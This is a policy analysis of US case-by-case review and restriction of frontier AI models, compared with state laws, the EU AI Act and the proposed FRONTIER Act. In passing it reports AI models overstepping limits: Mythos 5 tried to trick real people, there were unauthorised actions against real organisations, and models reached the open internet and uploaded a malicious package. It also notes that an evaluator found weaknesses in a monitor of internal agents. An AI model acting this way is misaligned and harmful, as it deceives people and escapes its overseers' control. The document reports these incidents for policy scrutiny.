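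In its reply to Mills, Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's reply deals with public releases and offers little reassurance to employees worried about internal use.

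### Why a review tied to release misses these models

The June order places its review before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, so it sets no time for reviewing a model that the developer plans to keep to itself. A company could still volunteer an internal model for review, but it has no obvious reason to, especially since officials reportedly prefer late submissions.

A company could also make money from an internal model without releasing it. Mills describes a proposal in which companies keep their most capable systems internal and customers use the systems' abilities through products for business, science or mathematics. If a drug company buys only the results of an internal model's work, it is hard to say that the drug company has received the model. The June order does not address this case.

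A slow or unpredictable review could encourage companies to keep models internal, because it makes release harder without affecting internal use. Nothing in Mills's account suggests that this drove the debate in November. Her sources talked about losing control of the models, and officials had cleared GPT-5.6 in 13 days.

Export controls could apply to an internal model, at least where a company's foreign employees work with the model's weights. But officials would first have to know that the model existed and why it was dangerous, and they would not learn this from a pre-release review.

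### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers' own policies go somewhat further than the government's review. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision, so the public may hear about a model well after staff have started to use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review a model goes through before staff can use it.

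In embedded assessments, outside evaluators work within the company with much the same access as employees. METR carried out the first in March 2026, three months before the directive. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or see the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

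In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators permanently, and Altman later promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November. It presents the arrangement as a voluntary step and notes that a White House accord has since recommended something similar for the whole industry.

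An embedded evaluator can examine things that a tester with a copy of the model cannot, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system, or whether an agent can give itself extra permissions. But evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, and companies may fear that a critical report will bring lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues think supervision, vetting and limits on what evaluators can take off the premises would manage most of the risk to secrets, as similar measures do in banking and nuclear power.

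They recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government agency. Officials could then learn about a dangerous internal model even if its developer never planned to release it.

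## What case-by-case decisions do to predictability

A release process is predictable when the people who depend on it can work out beforehand how it will treat a given model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) proposes a test of this, which a process passes if a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer all five questions. De Mooy published the questions on 5 August, the day after the White House briefed AI companies on its review framework.

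De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret. The questions concern procedure, so a review could pass or fail regardless of how strict it is. A predictable process can also produce bad decisions.

| Question | What De Mooy asks for | The US arrangement in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of dangerous capability and a stated standard of evidence | A classified threshold; the framework reportedly leaves key terms undefined |
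| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, with release as the default when it ends | Up to 30 days, with no public rule for when they start or what follows |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Officials clear named partners; the names and criteria are secret |
| How can a developer contest a decision? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority | No known procedure |
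| What does the public learn? | Yearly figures, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | No regular reports; the companies themselves announced both June restrictions |

Only the second question has even a partial public answer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, so the process is probably more predictable for them than for anyone else.

De Mooy wants a developer to know before training ends whether officials will review its model. By then the company has spent much of the money for the model and may have promised customers a release date. American export rules have offered this kind of certainty for decades. They set out the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered controls, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

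The 30-day period is a real limit only if the developer knows what happens when it ends. De Mooy would let the developer release the model at that point unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June directive cited legal powers but gave no reasons. As far as the public knows, the request to OpenAI cited no legal power and gave no reasons.

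### A worked example

Suppose a government must either make every new model wait 30 days for a review or leave most launches alone and sometimes intervene. The delays below are those of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, but the odds are invented for illustration.

| Outcome under discretion | Assumed chance | Time lost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do nothing | 80% | 0 days | 0 days |
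| Officials ask for a limited launch | 15% | 13 days | 1.95 days |
| Officials force a shutdown after launch | 5% | 19 days | 0.95 days |
| Average | | | 2.9 days |

On these assumptions, the average time lost is about ten times as long under the fixed review as under discretion. A shutdown would have to last about 560 days for the two averages to be equal.

Discretion is still harder to plan for. Under the fixed review, a developer that wants to launch on 1 September submits its model on 2 August, then books advertising and signs up customers. Under discretion, it has a one-in-five chance of disruption. The average delay of three days is little help in planning, because no individual launch is delayed by three days. If the developer launches six models a year and the risk to each is independent, it has a 74% chance of at least one disruption that year and a 26% chance of at least one shutdown.

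The developer could allow 19 days for every launch and still beat the fixed review, but only because the example supplies both the odds and the longest possible delay. Real developers know neither. On 18 June, the forecasting company FutureSearch expected Fable 5 to return around 22 July, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January 2027 (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). The model came back on 1 July. Developers can't easily choose a sensible margin when the plausible delays run from two weeks to more than seven months.

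A margin before launch also doesn't protect customers from a shutdown afterwards, which harms them in a different way. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that a delay before launch generally affects all businesses at once, so it has little effect on competition between them. The exceptions are that a rival may get the model early as a trusted partner, or a business may be waiting for the new model to fix a fault in the old one.

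By the time a model is shut down after launch, customers may have rewritten software around it, trained staff to use it and made promises to their own clients. They then have to undo this work within hours. The table counts a day of shutdown the same as a day of delay, which understates the damage done by discretion. If a day of shutdown did ten times as much damage as a day of delay, discretion would on average do as much damage as about 11 days of delay. It would do more damage than the fixed review only if a day of shutdown were about 30 times as damaging as a day of delay. That seems unlikely for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, but it could be true for a company that runs its main service on one model.

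### Effects on business customers

The measured harm to customers in June was small, mostly because Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed online. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), the research firm Gartner called the directive the first time a government had blocked a model already in use, but judged the immediate effect on organisations to be limited. Many businesses also had alternatives. In a survey done before the shutdown, 81% of enterprises were using or testing at least three model families, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*.

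Some customers lost work in progress. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that British researchers were studying the model, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it when "a foreign government" switched it off (quoted in CXM, 2026). Carns gave no figures. After three days, these were presumably early trials, so the June shutdown is weak evidence of what would happen if the government shut down a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

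Advisers quickly told businesses to prepare for that possibility. Gartner recommended ranking every process that used the two models by how critical it was, and choosing replacements instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model. People might have to take back work that only the newest model could do. Gartner also warned that most contracts with AI suppliers did not provide for a suspension by a government. In *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* (2026), it urged companies to pay for backup models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that customers consider whether they needed to check their own users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

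These precautions cost money even if no second shutdown happens, but nobody seems to have measured how many companies took them. Some of the precautions would have been sensible anyway, because a supplier can also have an outage or go bankrupt.

Predictions of wider commercial damage have not held up well so far. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the directive would have a "chilling effect" on research and might make OpenAI think twice about its next model. He expected Anthropic and the government to settle within 48 hours, then clash again six weeks later. They took 18 days to settle, and Fable 5 was still on sale six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

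FutureSearch left its central estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, since most customers used other models. But it cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered the bottom of its range for the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. Investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product. After Lutnick lifted the control, FutureSearch raised the bottom of the range back up to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast in June. Any lasting effect of the directive was too small to keep Anthropic from going public, though it may still have cost investors money.

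### Effects on smaller and open-weight developers

There are many predictions about how smaller developers will be affected, but almost no measurements. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit one for review, or what a submission would involve. Some feared that customers would come to prefer government-reviewed closed models. De Mooy suggests letting companies advertise that a model has completed the review, as an incentive to volunteer. If officials did this while still excluding open-weight models, they would give those developers' customers another reason to switch to closed models.

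Others told Nolan that the exclusion could instead help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. Both effects are possible because customers want different things. A bank might want to show its own regulator that the government has examined the model it uses. A foreign ministry might choose an open-weight model because the US government cannot turn it off. No published sales figures show which effect is larger.

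Small businesses that use AI but don't develop it may be at more of a disadvantage. As Hayes and colleagues note, a growing company may not get into a developer's early-access programme, and while a new model is on hold it may have to take engineers off other work to deal with faults in the old one. A large bank with trusted-partner status already has the new model. The June order is only partly responsible for this advantage, since developers chose their early customers before it too.

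### Effects on allied governments

The June directive cut off America's allies along with its adversaries. Two days later, the European Commission warned that such controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that leaders at that week's G7 summit discussed relying less on American companies, though they knew they could not do without the leading models.

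*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the directive and the June order will push other countries towards building their own models or adopting open-weight ones, including Chinese ones. It cites a European package on technological sovereignty and a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and other companies to design a British frontier model. These are weak evidence that the directive changed anyone's plans, because both projects became public at about the same time as the directive and work on them must have begun earlier. Another of RUSI's examples, the Latin American model Latam-GPT, dates from February.

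The administration's own export policy may also have suffered. In July 2025 Trump set up a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, with faster reviews of export licences. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that abruptly cutting off all foreign users showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers. He may be right about the message this sent, but Axios names no country that turned down a package because of it.

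The best-documented delay concerns the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In the spring, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos model after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, according to The Next Web (2026). At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join the organisations testing the model (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use it securely.

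Less than two weeks later, Lutnick's directive barred all foreigners from Mythos 5, the newer version. After he lifted it, the model was at first still limited to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

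About 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer and that announcement, and the directive was in force for only 18 of them. Disagreement over the nature and scope of ENISA's access had begun before the directive and went on for months. The American government may have had some influence after June too, because Anthropic was still consulting it about which other partners could have the model. So it is impossible to say how much of the delay the government caused.

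The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts ENISA's long wait for Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its quick access to OpenAI's Astra, which it got within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. But Anthropic had more to negotiate than OpenAI did, because it has never made Mythos 5 generally available.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither side has said which safeguards are active on the version ENISA is testing. The Commission had said in the spring that it would use its new enforcement powers to get access if necessary (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Those powers took effect on 2 August, five weeks before the agreement was announced, but the Commission hasn't said whether they influenced it. RUSI considers the European approach better because its legal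 basis is public. De Mooy's questions still apply to it, because it is unclear what the EU would do if ENISA found a serious problem.

### The case for discretion

New dangers can appear faster than an agency can write rules about them. In UK AISI's July tests, for example, Mythos 5 tried to trick real people. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. Officials writing a list of triggers in June could easily have left out this behaviour.

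The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports this argument up to a point, because no procedure with a public comment period could have dealt with Amazon's warning in time. But the need for speed does not explain why, two weeks later, Lutnick still had not published his reasons or the conditions for lifting the control. The argument is much weaker for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, so they had time to write down their concerns.

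Officials may also have evidence they can't reveal. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign group is planning to use a particular model against a power grid, and publishing this would alert the group. Outsiders can't rule out that similar secret evidence prompted either intervention. However, the known evidence against Fable 5 came from a private company, and officials later went through it with Anthropic. De Mooy's standard would also let officials remove sensitive details from a written explanation, so secret evidence more often justifies shortening the explanation than withholding it.

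Another argument is that developers can game a published threshold. De Mooy concedes this for thresholds based on training compute. A developer can keep a training run just below the limit, use better algorithms to get more from the same computation, or add abilities after training with little extra computation. De Mooy would therefore use a published number only as a first screen, back it up with tests of dangerous abilities, and let officials update the criteria.

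Gaming was not an issue in either June intervention, since both developers had shown officials their models before launch. Discretion also led to a restriction on Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, that a sensible threshold might have avoided.

### The case against discretion

Officials who help choose a model's early customers can easily favour some companies over others. RUSI expects companies to try hard to get trusted-partner status because it will be valuable. It also argues that without a common standard, each developer has to bargain with the government alone. A company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was, can't easily refuse a request.

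The result may also depend on which official a company reaches. In June, Axios described companies as "navigating personalities" when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross disagreed about the response to Anthropic. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together.

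The two interventions do not prove favouritism. OpenAI got a request before launch and Anthropic got a binding order after launch, but officials received Amazon's warning only after Fable 5 was public. The delays of 13 and 19 days were also fairly similar.

The evidence of retaliation is stronger, though it comes from Anthropic's separate dispute with the Defense Department. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic and had acted without first giving it the process that the Fifth Amendment requires (*Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order*, 2026). The ruling is little evidence of Lutnick's motives in June, but other developers know about it, and one that expects to need a quick decision on its next model has a reason not to criticize the government publicly. Published criteria would give that developer a standard to cite if officials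 treated it unfairly.

Government discretion may also discourage companies from reporting problems. Amazon told officials about a flaw, and a day later the product was offline for everyone, including Amazon's own customers. The next company to find a jailbreak may prefer to tell only the developer, especially if it sells or relies on the model. A competitor has the opposite incentive, because reporting a flaw to officials might take a rival's product off the market. If the government published a severity scale, a company reporting a minor flaw would have less reason to fear a shutdown, and a competitor would have less chance of causing one.

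So far companies have not obviously become more secretive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their own models over the summer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported on 9 September that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. But outsiders know only about the problems that companies disclose or someone else discovers, so they would probably not notice if a company had started to withhold some.

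## Rules proposed or adopted in place of case-by-case decisions

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to get approval before a release. The laws mostly set out what developers must publish, report and test. Some proposals in Congress go further and would let an official stop a model or keep it off the market until an auditor had cleared it.

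### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law does not require officials to read the report before release or allow them to delay the release.

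The law gives the developer's own promises more force. A company whose framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold would break the law by releasing one, and the state could seek a fine of up to $1 million. But the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could weaken a threshold and release the model before publishing either.

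New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A yearly audit can reveal that a company ignored its own rules, but by then the model may have been on sale for months.

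CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills and finds that the strictest ones failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. In 2024, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which contains no such ban.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

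The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a more detailed code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release and promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The developer judges this itself and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

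Once a model is released, the Commission has much more power over it than the American states do. Under Article 92 of the Act it can evaluate the model itself, and under Article 93 it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. This differs from the request OpenAI received in June. A company that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company that objects can go to the EU's courts. However, the Act sets no maximum length for a restriction.

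### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the week of the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would write CAISI into law, with a director who oversees evaluations of American and rival systems. For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, though states could still regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws.

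LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but did not want Congress to pass it as written. It asked for narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on frontier models that they had developed as part of the same project (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of the four, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the day of introduction, when the House sent the bill to two committees.

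The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, and each group also has the duties of the groups below it:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the department.
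- A company that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safeguards continuously.

Under the registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing. This is not a licence, because the filing lists little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the department has no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The bill does license verifiers, but only if an under secretary of commerce finds that they are independent of the AI industry and that their testing plans are adequate.

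The verifier would report at least every six months and would cover models that only the company's staff use, which the June order's review does not cover. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found that they did not, it could recommend changes but not impose them. It would have to alert the commerce secretary only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have 72 hours to do so.

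Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of verification, prefers competing verifiers to a testing method fixed in statute, because the technology changes faster than any law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, they would be only partly accountable. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had approved proved unsafe, but nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, so much would depend on how strictly the department policed conflicts of interest.

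### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by acting without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

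The secretary would normally start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, he would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. The order would have to state its basis, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. It would lapse after at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate.

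A final order would need a full written finding, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it as arbitrary and capricious.

If the law had been in force on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline that evening. But Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and the conditions for bringing the model back online. It could have applied at once to have the order lifted, and Lutnick would have had to answer by 26 June. A provisional order would have expired by 27 July.

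Under the bill, Anthropic would still not have had ordinary court review. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one existed, except for some constitutional claims, and Lutnick lifted the actual control after 18 days. The public might not have seen the order either, because the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days.

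It is also unclear whether Anthropic's main defence, that less capable models could find the same flaws, would have worked. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Anthropic could instead have argued that such help was already publicly available and so did not count as help with a weapon. The department might have accepted that argument, but the bill's wording doesn't settle it.

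The bill responds most directly to the June interventions with a clause that makes Section 8 the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause covers any action whose "purpose or effect" is to limit a release, so it might apply to phone calls like the ones OpenAI received. However, the fear that keeps a company from refusing such a call may also keep it from suing.

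Officials could also cite a different reason, such as the "diversion risks" in Lutnick's second letter or the fear of China copying a model. Neither is obviously an imminent catastrophe, so an export-control order written in those terms might still stand. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review of every restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used", which would close this gap. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, whereas the bill only requires the secretary to notify Congress.

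| | State laws | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders |
| Who tests | The developer; Illinois adds a yearly audit | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | The developer, an auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier |
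| Can officials stop a release? | No | Yes, but no release needs prior approval | Yes, by emergency order |
| Time limit on a restriction | None needed | None fixed | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Appeal | Courts, if the state seeks a fine | EU courts | A hearing, then a federal court |
| What the public sees | Frameworks and model reports | Summaries from signatories where needed | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audits and final orders |

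The FRONTIER Act would resolve most of De Mooy's five questions about predictability, but it doesn't cover which partners get early access. It would also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its ban on enforcing state rules about transparency, audits and incident reports would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the verifiers would come later still. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (June 2026) warned of this kind of gap when she examined an OpenAI proposal that would also replace state laws. Congress could fix the problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

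### Other federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in July after the Hugging Face attack, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. The department could order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Capability is a much lower bar than imminent risk, since a model can have a dangerous ability and good safeguards. The two bills would also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act recognises no other power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless the law granting it refers to Section 8. Congress would have to reconcile them if it wanted both.

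*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a company is usually at fault if it fails to take reasonable precautions. Courts generally decide what is reasonable after something has gone wrong, so such a duty gives developers less guidance before a launch than a list of required tests would.

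Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a system closer to licensing on 7 October. Under her plan, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape from test environments. Open-source models would have specialised standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the plan as principles for Congress, so it is not yet a bill. An auditor's refusal could keep a model off the market just as an official's could, so any bill would need a deadline for the audit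 and a way to challenge the result.

In June, the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, differed on whether the government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the launch, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would then be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

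In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

That wait is two to three times as long as the June order's 30-day maximum, and it would mainly restrict use inside the company, where a release review has no effect. The company could still sell the model to customers during the wait. The wait would be harder to enforce than a release date, because AI already writes much of the leading developers' code, and someone would have to decide when ordinary help with programming becomes help with building the next model. Evaluators inside the company could at least see how staff were using the model.

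### Whether rules would entrench the largest companies

A company with thousands of staff can handle an audit more easily than a start-up can, and it has more influence over how officials write the rules. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Khan objects more specifically to OpenAI's proposal, calling its audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it tries to join the leading developers. CAISI would also develop its testing methods with the companies it evaluates, which in practice would be today's largest.

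The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies, and the FRONTIER Act does this fairly generously. It requires no audit until a developer has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Nobody knows what the audits would cost, but even $10 million a year would add only about 3% to that spending. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so extending the audits to smaller companies would require a new law. This protects start-ups, but a cheaply trained model with a dangerous ability could escape the duties, as could a developer that had trained its model below the computing threshold.

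Written rules also have to be compared with the secret August framework, which three of the largest developers helped edit. A small developer can read a statute and comment on a proposed regulation, so it is probably better off under the FRONTIER Act than under the present arrangement. The objection is stronger against Cantwell's plan, because an audit before every release could delay a small company's only product. The burden would depend largely on which models her standards covered and who paid for the audits.

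### What the Constitution allows

If a model's weights count as speech, a law requiring developers to get permission before releasing them could violate the First Amendment. No court has settled the question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. Its main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. The trial court treated his source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine.

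Weights are more like object code, since nobody can learn an idea just by reading billions of numbers. But *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent, and researchers who study published weights might say that the weights do communicate something. Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect what people write with a model, so a court could object to a release ban even if it thought the weights were just a tool. Both writers favour approval rules, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development, so they may be somewhat optimistic about how such rules would fare.

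A licence requirement could be constitutional even if weights are speech. Courts are most hostile to orders that forbid someone to publish particular information, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Mark and Scher think a release licence would instead count as an "administrative prior restraint", which courts can accept if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed period and go to court to defend any ban, and it required a prompt ruling from the court.

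The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have trouble meeting that standard. They have fixed time limits, but the developer has to bring the lawsuit and may have to wait about six weeks for a final order before it can. The bill preserves court challenges to the constitutionality of Section 8 itself, but it is less clear that a developer could immediately challenge a particular order for violating its rights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licence for weights, whether or not the weights turn out to be speech. For Section 8, this could mean requiring the government to seek a judge's approval within days. That would be a small burden in a real emergency, because the order could stay in force while the judge considered it.

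The speech argument is probably stronger for open-weight models than for models that stay on a company's servers, because releasing weights is much more like publishing. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Officials may therefore have the most legal difficulty blocking the release of these models, which they cannot recall afterward.

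Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system for AI models would need a new statute. An agency that tried to base one on export-control law, which does not mention AI models, would be open to legal challenge, though courts often give the government more leeway on national security. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be unlikely to fail this test, because it specifies the official, the models covered and the power granted.

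Mark and Scher see less danger in the constitutional guarantee of due process, provided the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They worry more that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act gives the department 180 days to write each of its three main sets of rules through notice and comment, and several new frontier models could appear in that time.

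### The case for regular voluntary testing

Some people would rather keep testing voluntary and make it routine. CAISI and UK AISI already have the staff, tools and working relationships, and a developer that agrees to a test has no reason to sue over it. Testers can change their methods as soon as models change, without waiting for a new regulation. Loesel preferred voluntary tests because they need no new powers.

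Regular testing would need fixed terms, which the present agreements lack. Developers could agree to submit every model above a stated level of ability, provide a version without safeguards, and allow at least 20 business days for testing. The institutes could publish a summary after each release, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The Great American AI Act's section on CAISI would help by making the center permanent, and Congress could pass that section alone.

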